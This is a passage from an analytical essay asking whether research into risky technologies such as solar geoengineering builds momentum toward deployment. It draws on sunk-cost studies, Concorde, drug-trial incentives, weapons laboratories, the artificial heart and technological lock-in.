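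People gradually stopped caring what they had paid for a ticket, but in decisions about projects the sunk-cost effect was strongest when a long time had passed since the first investment. That would be worrying for research programmes that last for decades. However, time spent on a project is itself a kind of investment, and the meta-analysis couldn't separate its effect from that of the money.

Familiarity with economics made no significant difference in either case. Arkes and Blumer had found the same when they gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs in lectures that semester. Older people were less susceptible to the sunk-cost effect when deciding whether to use something they had bought, but age made no measurable difference to decisions about whether to continue a project. Most of the experiments on projects used students and hypothetical scenarios.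 Only three samples consisted of non-students who knew some economics, the group that most resembles the people who run research programmes.

Scientists invest effort as well as money, and the evidence on effort used to be poor. An early study reported that people who had worked harder on a choice between products were more likely to stick with it, but direct attempts to replicate the result failed. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Participants could solve a hard arithmetic problem to advance an imaginary project, which then had a 40 to 60% chance of paying off. Some projects turned out to need a second problem solved. In the laboratory, the odds of agreeing to solve a second problem were about 4.5 times the odds of agreeing to solve a first. Online, they were about 8 times as high.

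Remaining costs complicate this result too. People considering the first problem knew that a second might follow, while people considering the second had only that one left. A better test is whether people were more willing to continue after a harder first problem. They were, but only if the second problem was also hard. Bogdanov and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of effort and time.

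### Continuing to do harm

A few experiments come closer to the question of deployment because participants had to consider harming others. In *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019), participants imagined that they were developing a cure for a painful disease through experiments that killed monkeys, and then learned that another company was selling a better and cheaper cure. In one version they had killed 900 monkeys and needed to kill 100 more. In the other they needed to kill 100 and had not yet begun. Both groups faced the same remaining harm for the same result, so the comparison is cleaner than the one with the plane. Other participants considered whether to demolish the homes on 100 plots of land to finish a highway, after another branch of government had started on a bridge that would relieve the traffic better.

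People were more willing to go ahead with a project that involved killing monkeys or demolishing homes if the killing or demolition had already started. The effect was 0.68 standard deviations for monkeys and 0.83 for homes, compared with 0.26 for projects that used up pine trees and 0.36 for those that used up empty government land. Meyers and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that sunk costs matter more when an act is immoral, because people may have thought of the monkeys as a bigger investment than the trees.

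In another experiment, Meyers and colleagues asked whether going ahead would be morally acceptable. Past harm raised these ratings too, by 0.36 standard deviations for the monkeys and 0.31 for the homes. This is relevant to Andow's worry that the process leading to deployment may not be sensitive enough to moral reasons, because a committee that had accepted some harm might sincerely see the next harm as more acceptable. However, the shift was modest, and the researchers excluded about a third of the people they recruited because those people failed comprehension questions.

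Even in these experiments, people were deciding whether to finish a project. Hardly anyone has tested whether people would release something dangerous because they had paid to study it, and the answer could well be different. An unfinished plane is useless, so stopping wastes the money spent on it. But a programme meant to find out whether a technology is safe has succeeded even if it finds that the technology isn't, and its funders need not feel that they wasted anything. If so, reluctance to waste should be weaker after research than after development, when people have built something that only deployment can put to use. Deploying a dangerous technology may also risk far greater harm than the choices in the experiments did, which might make people think harder about stopping.

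### Good reasons to persist

Past investment in a project can be a good reason to continue it, partly because the investment can provide information. Arkes and Blumer discuss someone who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. If buses come every twenty minutes and the person has waited fifteen, the next one is at most five minutes away, so the wait is a reason to stay. Similarly, a laboratory that has spent years on a problem may have ruled out most of the designs that don't work. The knowledge gained justifies continuing in such cases, and a simple check is to ask whether the same findings would justify it if somebody else had paid for them.

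Reputation can also be a reason to continue. A manager who cancels a project publicly admits misjudging it, which is especially damaging for someone with no other project to show. Persisting can therefore be rational for the manager but bad for the organisation, just as finishing could be rational for the developer but bad for society. Politicians also care about how stopping looks. When Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Denton said that ending a project with $1.1 billion invested in it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer accept that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but point out that the supporters evidently expected this argument to persuade people.

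The third defence is commitment. Some people pay for a year at the gym so that they will feel obliged to go. Governments and companies may not start a joint project without some assurance that their partners won't leave halfway through. A commitment is useful because it holds even when one side has second thoughts, but that is a serious drawback if the second thoughts are about safety.

### Concorde

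An older name for the sunk-cost effect is the "Concorde effect", after the supersonic airliner. Britain and France agreed to build the aircraft in November 1962, when British ministers expected development to cost £150–170 million. By the time commercial flights began in 1976, the cost had passed £1.3 billion, according to *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), an article on the British government's history blog. Only the two countries' own airlines took the aircraft.

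British ministers, at least, spent years looking for a way out of Concorde, although the usual explanation is that the governments kept going because they had already spent so much. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) records a seminar at which former ministers, officials and engineers looked back on the project. Philip Jones, who had run it for the government in the early 1970s, recalled that ministers considered cancelling it every three to six months and "would have got out of it if they could". He said that lawyers had kept the project going at first.

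The lawyers were concerned about the 1962 treaty, which had no break clause, as a minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard 1973). When Harold Wilson's new Labour government tried to cancel Concorde in 1964, the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told MPs that the treaty did not provide for indemnities if it ended (Hansard 1964). But the government's law officers advised that France could sue in The Hague, would win, and might get about £200 million. Eileen Denza, who did the legal research, explained that Britain would have had to compensate France for its losses. France would then have had all the credit for the aircraft, and Britain would still have paid half the bill. *A Treaty too Far?*, a history by Johnman and Lynch, describes the argument that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. Ministers who accepted that argument were weighing future costs rather than money already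 spent.

By 1970 the cabinet also had a calculation of the remaining costs. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* cites a memorandum in which the cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, advised that even if ministers wrote off everything spent so far, any further spending would make a loss on the most favourable assumptions. A commercial developer with no treaty would have stopped, but Edward Heath's government carried on because it feared damages of £40–230 million and did not want to anger France while negotiating to join the European Economic Community.

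The fate of other British aircraft supports this reading. Within a few months of reprieving Concorde in January 1965, the same Labour government cancelled three military aircraft, including the TSR2 bomber, which Jenkins remembered as a much bigger and more advanced project. If reluctance to waste money had been decisive, it should have saved the TSR2 as well. The comparison isn't perfect, because Jenkins also thought cancelling all four projects within six months would have been going much too far.

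Psychology played some part. Jenkins was afraid that critics would bring up the £200 million whenever the government was short of money, and that the damages "would assume much more reality than the money we were saving". This is the fear of looking wasteful that Arkes and Blumer describe, although it concerned a future payment rather than money already spent. Optimism also persisted at the British manufacturer. In 1967 Peter Champion, a forecaster there, predicted delays and much higher costs. Colleagues called his paper dangerous nonsense, and the managing director told him to tear it up, though the director later changed his mind. The company also had contracts to protect, so its optimism need not have come from sunk costs. In discussing the French side, Sakade emphasises national prestige and jobs in Toulouse.

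Ministers may have feared the treaty more than they should have. Jenkins later received high-level hints, which he couldn't verify, that France would have accepted cancellation without going to court if Britain had held firm in early 1965. Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty would have. Wilson, back in office in 1974, asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, about abandoning the project. Chirac said no, and the two countries eventually agreed to stop at 16 aircraft.

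Ministers had put themselves in this position very early. According to Owen, the draft agreement of July 1962 covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered the design of an aircraft, and the version signed on 29 November committed both countries to producing one, before anybody could be certain that a supersonic airliner would work. Officials told the seminar that the break clause was left out deliberately. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, had said that you couldn't begin something so big with the French assuming you were going to stop. Denza's colleagues had heard that the aim was to prevent the French from backing out.

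Concorde was hard to stop mainly because ministers had signed a promise to build it. A government can fund research for years without signing such a promise, although critics of research can fairly point to how quickly Concorde's feasibility study turned into one.

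## Careers, organisations and lobbies

A research programme can acquire defenders even when no treaty protects it. In Jamieson's account, these defenders are the researchers, whom governments also consult as experts on whether to continue. Funding attracts or trains specialists whose skills may be worth much less elsewhere, so their salaries, laboratories and standing come to depend on the programme.

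Governments also hear much less from everybody else. Suppose a programme costs £60 million a year in a country of 60 million people. Ending it would save each resident £1 a year but might cost five hundred people their jobs, so ministers would probably hear mainly from those five hundred. The people who would bear the risks of deployment may have even less say. If SAI shifted the tropical rains, farmers who lost their crops might have no vote in the country that paid for the research.

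Careers and funding can bias experts in favour of a technology without anyone being dishonest. *Arms and the Man*, an essay on military science in Dissent, remarks that "scientists are not bribed to work on weapons research", but that their laboratories have come to depend on defence money. People also tend to choose a field because they expect it to succeed. If a hundred engineers make honest guesses about whether a device will work, the twenty most hopeful are the most likely to spend their careers on it. A committee of those twenty will be too optimistic even if the hundred were right on average.

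Specialists also control much of the information, because they choose which tests to run and which results to bring to a minister's attention. A specialist who reports every result accurately may still never have run the experiment most likely to produce unwelcome results. Some specialists have a direct financial interest too, such as AI company staff who own shares in their employers.

### Cancer drugs

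The best measurements of this mechanism come from drug companies, because every candidate drug goes through a similar sequence of trials. Phase I trials mainly test safety, usually on fewer than thirty people. Phase II trials also look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials may involve thousands of patients. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next, more expensive one.

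Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that publicly traded companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with "early-stage" ones, defined as those with revenue below $30 million a year. Early-stage companies typically had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development, but because they were classified by revenue, some may have had more drugs in development.

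In their model, a Phase II trial costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth *X*, and the drug is worth *A* if the company stops now. The company should continue if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. But a manager who would lose a job or years of expertise if the project ended also gets a private benefit, *b*, from continuing, and will continue if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*.

In an invented example, a drug has a 10% chance of success and would then be worth $300 million. The trial costs $35 million, and the drug is worthless if the company abandons it. Continuing would lose $5 million on average, so the company should stop, but a manager for whom continuing is worth $6 million will go ahead. If the chance of success were only 5%, the expected loss would be $20 million and even this manager would stop. A bias of this kind therefore changes decisions mainly when they are close.

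Guedj and Scharfstein argued that senior managers at mature companies choose among many drugs and have little reason to favour any particular one. They therefore expected early-stage companies to take more of their drugs into Phase II and to get worse results there, and they found both. Early-stage companies moved 61% of their candidates into Phase II within two years, against 45% for mature companies. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in early-stage companies' Phase II trials, against 12% in mature companies' trials. The pattern was strongest among early-stage companies with at least $30 million in cash.

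| | Mature | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Share of all candidates that did both | 16% | 13% | 2% |

Larger potential payoffs, which would justify accepting longer odds, do not seem to explain the gap between early-stage and mature companies. The gap hardly changed when Guedj and Scharfstein controlled for market size and for how many earlier drugs had worked in the same way. The drugs that early-stage companies launched also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million for mature companies, though there were only seven such launches.

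Guedj and Scharfstein argue that the companies with more cash did so much worse than the others because they didn't have to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial. Investors will refuse if the drug looks poor. Small companies may also run their trials badly because they lack experience, but inexperience alone wouldn't explain the gap between companies with more and less cash. However, cash was not randomly assigned, and the 3% in the table is one drug out of 31.

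The data can't show whether managers were protecting their jobs or sincerely believed in their drugs, and Guedj and Scharfstein accept that *b* could represent over-optimism. The right remedy depends on which motive was at work, because changing how a company pays its managers won't make them less optimistic.

This is good evidence that careers can keep weak research going, but much weaker evidence that they lead to unjustified deployment. Early-stage companies pushed more drugs through the first checkpoint, but a smaller share of their candidates reached Phase III, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only 6% of them, compared with 15% for mature companies. The later trials seem to have caught most of the mistakes, although shareholders and the patients who took part were harmed, whereas SAI has no equivalent of a Phase II trial.

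### Pay and personal responsibility

Guedj and Scharfstein may have judged large companies too favourably. In *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) examined 3,802 drug projects at 42 of the world's largest drug companies between 2006 and 2020. Some were in-licensed, meaning that the large company had acquired the right to develop a drug discovered by another company, usually a start-up. The overall success rate was 13.6% for in-licensed projects and 5.3% for the companies' own.

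The share of these companies that tied executives' pay to research goals, such as moving a set number of drugs into the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. Hal Barron, then head of research at the drug company GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." Where managers had such incentives, the companies' own drugs did worse in Phase II relative to in-licensed ones, and the gap widened after companies introduced the incentives. Da Rin and colleagues found no such harm in the other phases. They suggest that Phase II is when project teams have the most information that their superiors lack.

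Da Rin and colleagues found two other reasons for the difference in success rates, but neither accounts for the effect of pay. Companies picked in-licensed drugs that analysts already considered more promising than similar in-house ones, but companies with and without the incentives were about equally good at picking drugs. The companies' contracts also made in-licensed drugs harder to drop for commercial reasons, but excluding projects that companies had dropped to concentrate on others did not change the Phase II result.

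Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether in-licensed drugs do better. *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, Guedj's 2005 doctoral thesis, compared 447 projects that large companies ran in alliance with a smaller discoverer to about 3,600 of the companies' own projects. The companies continued the alliance projects more often, but those projects succeeded less often. Guedj attributed this to rigid contracts. A contract that stops a company from abandoning a good drug for the wrong reasons may also stop it from abandoning a bad one, so the overall effect could easily differ between periods and samples.

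In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied the role of individual executives, using data on more than 10,000 clinical trial projects at US companies. Companies were less likely to stop a project if its previous phase had overrun unexpectedly. A fairly typical increase in delay (one standard deviation) cut the chance of stopping by 4 percentage points, from an average of 31%. The delayed drugs didn't look any better than the others. The result also held when Guenzel and Liu counted only the delay caused by congestion at trial sites, which should have nothing to do with a drug's quality.

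The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the delayed phase, and it was also stronger when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price. This evidence, from real decisions worth millions of dollars, supports Staw's idea that personal responsibility makes people persist. A lack of other drugs to work on did not explain the result, so Guedj and Scharfstein's mechanism can't be the only one.

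Guenzel and Liu also examined effects on patients, the closest measure of unjustified deployment in this literature. Drugs that reached the market because delays had made companies persist with them had slightly more harmful side effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. This persistence also made companies more likely to bring out drugs for diseases with few existing treatments.

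Organisational pressures can also work against research. Mace (2023), in *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*, found that short-term falls in the stock market led publicly traded drug companies to abandon early-stage projects. A programme whose backers need to please investors may end for reasons unrelated to its merits.

### Weapons laboratories

Weapons laboratories have no equivalent of the FDA. Their main customer is the government that funds them, and secrecy keeps many possible critics from seeing the evidence.

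Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, later held senior posts at the Pentagon and came to distrust weapons development. Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* quotes his 1970 book *Race to Oblivion*, in which he warned against "hard sell technologists" and wrote that the technological side of the arms race "has a life of its own". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the American armed services wanted six missile programmes, but York thought three were enough. The Air Force also wanted the B-70 bomber and a nuclear-powered bomber, although he considered the existing B-52 sufficient.

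In March 1958, York advised President Eisenhower to accept a Soviet offer to suspend nuclear testing. Eisenhower listened instead to York's former colleagues in the weapons business, along with the secretary of state and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and accepted only after seven more months and two more series of tests. Because two powerful officials agreed with the weapons designers, it is hard to know how much the designers' advice mattered. Their enthusiasm for a weapon did not always lead to its deployment either, since neither the B-70 nor the nuclear-powered bomber entered service.

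Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British defence ministry from 1960 to 1971, made a similar complaint in *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982). He argued that demand for new nuclear weapons often began with laboratory technicians, who thought of a device and then helped to formulate a military need for it. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, he said that every war game he knew of about a nuclear battle in Europe had ended in devastation or escalation, and that none had shown that either side could win. He also said that nobody who decided to bring nuclear artillery shells into Europe had ever seen one fired.

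That looks like a decision made with too little attention to the reasons against it, though the people behind such weapons could be sincere. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, York said that he and others had thought at the time that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were usable and a good idea. In 1952, with the Korean War under way and the Berlin blockade a recent memory, he had seen American technology as the West's only important advantage.

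York and Zuckerman were insiders recalling arguments they had often lost. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the process more systematically in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, using memoirs, declassified intelligence and Soviet documents to compare how the two superpowers developed nuclear weapons. He divided the American process into five stages. Scientists or military officers saw a technical possibility, built support among colleagues and officials, and promoted the idea more widely. An outside event such as a war then gave them an opening, and finally political leaders endorsed the weapon.

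American battlefield nuclear weapons followed this pattern. Evangelista (1989), in *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, notes that the Army's staff college ran a course on the implications of atomic weapons in 1947–48, but its syllabus contains no sign that anyone considered using them to support troops on the battlefield. Scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, were soon promoting that use, and the Korean War helped their case. Evangelista traces "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, mainly to physicists and weapons designers connected with Livermore. By March 1982, a year before Reagan announced the plan, spending on missile defence had already risen by 57% in a year. Even so, the United States never deployed the space-based shield its promoters had imagined.

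In the Soviet Union, the initiative came from the top. The system discouraged proposals from below, and laboratories did preparatory work until a foreign development persuaded the leadership to order a major effort. The Soviet Union still ended up with battlefield nuclear weapons. A lobby of scientists can therefore start the process, but a government may reach the same point without one. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued in *Science, technology and the arms race* (1981) that the build-up continued because the superpowers treated nuclear weapons mainly as political tools. If so, the laboratories were partly supplying what leaders already wanted.

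### The artificial heart

Jamieson's own example was the artificial heart. The US National Heart Institute began a programme to build one in 1964, hoping to have it ready within about six years, but it took much longer. In December 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah gave a device called the Jarvik-7 to Barney Clark, a retired dentist, who lived for 112 days attached by hoses to an air compressor. William Schroeder, who received one two years later, lived for 620 days but had several strokes.

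In May 1988, Claude Lenfant, who ran the institute's successor, decided to stop funding a permanent artificial heart and concentrate on pumps that assist the patient's own heart. Within two months he had to reverse the decision, because Senators Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts and Orrin Hatch of Utah, whose states were home to two of the research groups, threatened to hold up his agency's funding. This is close to the process Jamieson feared, since an informed official tried to end a programme on its merits and the programme's political allies stopped him.

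But the rescued research didn't lead to widespread use. It contributed to the AbioCor, a fully implantable heart that the FDA approved in 2006 under an exemption for rare conditions, but surgeons hardly used it. The FDA had withdrawn permission for the Jarvik-7 in 1990 because of problems with its manufacture and monitoring. It approved an improved version in 2004, but only for keeping patients alive until a transplant. In the trial behind that decision, 79% of patients with the device survived to transplant, compared with 46% of a smaller, non-randomised control group.

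Total artificial hearts are still rare and mostly temporary. Surgeons first implanted a newer model, the BiVACOR, in a patient in July 2024. An Australian man lived with one for more than 100 days, some of them outside hospital, before receiving a donor heart in March 2025. The assist pumps that Lenfant preferred have become a standard treatment for severe heart failure. The artificial heart's supporters could protect its budget, but they couldn't make doctors choose it over a device that worked better, or make the FDA approve it for uses the evidence didn't support.

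### Researchers who call for restraint

Specialists don't always defend the technology they know best. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* describes how their report deepened a split between scientists who wanted the bomb and those who thought refusing it would show a desire to end the arms race. President Truman went ahead anyway, and the commission later revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. More recently, some of the biologists working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, joined a call for nobody to create it.

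Both groups could object at little risk to their careers. The careers of Oppenheimer and most of his fellow advisers did not depend on the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer was promoting battlefield weapons as an alternative. The biologists could turn to related work, and no company was yet selling a mirror organism. York's views changed after he left Livermore. Restraint is most likely when researchers can use their skills elsewhere and warn of the risks before anyone has built an organisation around the product, and least likely when a group has one funder, one product and few other prospects.

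Specialists' advice is not always heeded, as the hydrogen bomb showed. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* suggests that scientists can often achieve more by creating institutions than by joining the policy process directly. It draws on the career of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later campaigned against nuclear weapons.

An institution can outweigh a lobby if it can demand evidence, has the power to refuse, and employs experts whose careers don't depend on approval. The FDA meets these conditions reasonably well. Rival specialists help too, as the developers of heart pumps did, but they need access to the evidence. Outsiders didn't have that access to the Soviet biological weapons complex because it was secret.

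SAI researchers differ a good deal in how much they would lose by stopping. A climate scientist who gets bad results from an SAI model can go back to studying monsoons. A company such as Stardust, which has hired lobbyists in Washington, is more like Guedj and Scharfstein's early-stage drug companies. No international regulator has the power to refuse its product.

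## Increasing returns and technological momentum

A technology can become hard to displace even when nobody lobbies for it, because each new user makes it a little more attractive to the next. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Engineers find and fix faults in machines already in use, garages stock parts for common cars, and a telephone is more useful when more people have one.

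In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can leave the choice between two technologies to chance. The version most people cite appeared in 1989. It took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote the original.

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and must then keep what they chose. Half naturally prefer A and half B, but everyone also gets more from a technology if more people have already chosen it.

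Suppose one group values technology A at 10 and B at 8, another values A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. At first, people in each group choose the technology they prefer. If A gets 4 adopters ahead, its lead adds 2 points, which cancels the second group's preference for B. Once A is 5 ahead, the second group chooses A too.

| A's lead over B | A's advantage for people who prefer A | A's advantage for people who prefer B |
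|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 27 | 23 |

After that, A's lead can only grow. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower it by one, and eventually one technology will get 5 ahead. This takes 25 adopters on average, if indifferent people follow their own taste. The whole future market, however large, therefore depends on the order in which a few dozen people happen to arrive. An observer who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

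Neither technology is better overall in this example. But suppose the people who prefer B value it at 14 instead of 10. The average person now values B at 11 and A at 9, before counting the benefit of other adopters. A needs a lead of 13 adopters to attract the people who prefer B, while B still needs a lead of only 5 to attract the rest. The probability that A reaches its lead first is 5/18, so the worse technology wins about 28% of the time, even though everyone has chosen sensibly. The worse technology can also win without any luck if it starts out ahead but improves more slowly with use.

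The cost of reversing the outcome rises quickly. When A is 5 ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than half a point would bring the people who prefer B back to it, but when A is 50 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 23. This is a simple form of Collingridge's dilemma, since intervention is cheapest before anyone knows which technology deserves help. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) describes simulations in which changing the strength of these effects, even by orders of magnitude, usually left the winner in place. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that escape requires pressure from outside the market and the technology, such as a political decision.

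Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as people use up the best dam sites. In Arthur's model, two technologies of this kind end up sharing the market regardless of the order in which adopters choose between them.

### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David wrote about in 1985. As Arthur tells the story, the typewriter inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical layout made his machine jam. He rearranged the letters so that, in most words, the typing bars came up from different directions. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned the layout because employers had the machines. QWERTY remained the standard even after better typewriters solved the jamming problem. David cited wartime US Navy tests of August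 Dvorak's rival layout, in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They considered the Navy tests badly designed, and pointed out that Dvorak was a naval officer at the time and may have been involved in them. In a 1956 government test, typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they previously had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than a comparison group who practised on QWERTY. If Dvorak's advantage was small or non-existent, employers had good reason not to pay for retraining.

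Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that path dependence often isn't a problem. Which side of the road a country drives on depends on its history, but either side works equally well. People also make reasonable choices that they regret once they learn more. Liebowitz and Margolis were concerned about "remediable" path dependence, in which people end up with a worse outcome although a better one was known, feasible and worth the cost of switching. They thought this was rare, because whoever owns a better technology can profit by helping people switch. For example, a firm with a much faster keyboard could pay to retrain typists.

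The critics' argument against research depends on something close to remediable path dependence, because a government that deploys a technology on good evidence and is then unlucky has not ignored reasons against it. But the explanation for why remediable cases are rare applies less well to dangerous technologies. A company can charge typists for a faster keyboard, but it can't easily charge strangers for not exposing them to a risk. If a technology mainly harms people who neither buy nor sell it, a safer replacement may earn nothing extra unless the government makes users pay for the harm.

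### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a closer case, because the choice of reactor affects the risk to people who live nearby. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Rival designs used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combined graphite with a gas coolant. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water came to dominate the market, although people considered it inferior, largely because of its early start in the US Navy.

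The Navy developed light-water reactors because it wanted compact reactors for submarines. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, grew out of the naval programme. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold several light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but gained experience that their rivals lacked. Light water succeeded even though, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate when civilian nuclear power began.

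No fair comparison shows how much worse light water was than its alternatives, because most of them never received as much money or operating experience. Britain did build a fleet of gas-cooled reactors, but the later ones suffered long delays and large cost overruns. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) writes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, goes further, claiming that light water blocked alternatives that were safer and more economical. The better-supported complaint is that light water's lead discouraged the search for something safer. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that this continued even after severe accidents.

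Gans's model suggests one reason for staying with the leading technology. In the model, people discover a technology's harms only by using it, and use without any sign of harm makes it look safer. Suppose technologies A and B each have a 30% chance of being harmful. If the whole economy uses A for a period and no harm appears, A's chance falls to zero, while B's stays at 30% because nobody has tried it. Treating one harmless period as proof of safety is too optimistic for harms that take decades to appear, as with lead in petrol, but the model shows how caution can favour the established technology. Gans also found that a government may do best to put more research into a leading technology that proves harmful, in the hope of improving it until its benefits exceed the harm, so concentrating research on one design isn't necessarily a sign of lock-in.

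Critics of research can cite Cowan's case as an example of how developing a technology for one purpose can lead to its use for another. A reactor that suited submarines became standard in power plants near cities without a fair comparison with the alternatives. However, the Navy was running these reactors at sea as well as studying them, so their head start came partly from deployment.

Although the light-water reactor became the standard design, utilities could still build coal or gas plants instead, or build nothing. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades.

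### From ammonia to petrol

The historian Thomas Hughes used the phrase "technological momentum" for the way a large technical system tends to keep going in the same direction. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* explains that changing direction often costs so much that the system appears to follow a predetermined path. Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 study of the German firm BASF's work on hydrogenation, which uses hydrogen at high pressure to make other chemicals.

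BASF began with ammonia, which it needed for fertiliser. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) reports that the firm's chemists tested 2,500 substances in about 6,500 experiments to find a cheap catalyst, and its engineers had to design steel vessels that hydrogen wouldn't destroy. BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913 and a second, at Leuna, in 1917. By the end of the First World War, the two plants could make 620 tonnes a day.

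BASF then used its high-pressure expertise to make methanol. In 1925–26, having merged into a larger company, IG Farben, it took up the chemist Friedrich Bergius's process for turning coal into oil. The process looked valuable because Germany had hardly any petroleum. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1933), the commercial plant at Leuna started operating in 1927.

Hughes argued that each project left the firm with experienced staff, specialised equipment and know-how that needed a new use. Making petrol from coal was an obvious next step, but it made commercial sense only if oil became scarce. But new oilfields and the Depression drove prices down. At the postwar trial of IG Farben's managers in Nuremberg, a prosecutor suggested that the firm had lost more than 300 million reichsmarks on hydrogenation by the end of 1933. The witness replied that this figure included the cost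 of experiments, according to the transcript reproduced by the Mazal Library.

Nazi newspapers attacked IG Farben's synthetic fuel programme before Hitler came to power. Two of the firm's managers went to see Hitler in 1932, and the trial judgment in the Mazal Library records that he promised to stop the attacks and support the programme. On 14 December 1933, the firm signed a contract with the economics ministry that guaranteed the price and volume of its petrol. Hughes saw the firm's commitment to hydrogenation as a major reason for this bargain. Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works with having "kept Germany fighting" in the Second World War. BASF's chemists could not have known that the Nazi government would be their customer when they took up the process in the mid-1920s.

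Other historians give more weight to people and politics. Peter Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, calls Hughes's study path-breaking, though he thinks his own later book supersedes it. Hayes emphasises the beliefs of Carl Bosch, who had led the work on ammonia and later headed IG Farben. Bosch's ideas about science, industry and the nation led him to oppose the Nazis, but also laid the basis for the Nazis to recruit the chemical industry.

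The Nazi state had its own reasons for wanting synthetic petrol. A witness at the trial, whose testimony is also in the Mazal Library, recalled that a state secretary, Gottfried Feder, had asked whether IG Farben could produce more petrol and had mentioned the government's wish to create jobs. The witness had told him that Leuna had to limit production to 100,000 tons for financial reasons. If so, the firm's momentum was enough to keep the plant running at a loss, but expansion needed the state's support.

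Historians also disagree about how freely German companies made such decisions. Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argue that the regime mostly offered inducements, which firms could refuse, and that managers weighed them as ordinary commercial prospects. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, replies that this account leaves out constant threats. In 1934, for example, the government forced reluctant companies to finance Brabag, a new synthetic fuel firm. This happened too late to explain a contract IG Farben signed in 1933, but the regime had already forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company before that contract was signed.

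Hayes describes a later episode that looks more like Hughes's momentum. In 1938–39, spending on new plants threatened to exhaust IG Farben's reserves, and the chairman, Hermann Schmitz, tried to cut it. He failed because several of his division heads preferred to expand with the state's help. The firm's internal pressures and the government's demands reinforced each other, and it is hard to say whether either alone would have sustained the spending.

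Hughes didn't think momentum was irresistible. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he rejected the idea that technology is a juggernaut dragging society behind it. He pointed out that small-town councils in Victorian England had stopped electrification for many years.

### Feedbacks during research

These models and cases mostly explain which technology wins, or why it persists, after people have started using it. The people in Arthur's model have to choose A or B and can't refuse both. IG Farben had been making petrol at Leuna for six years before it signed its contract with the Nazi government.

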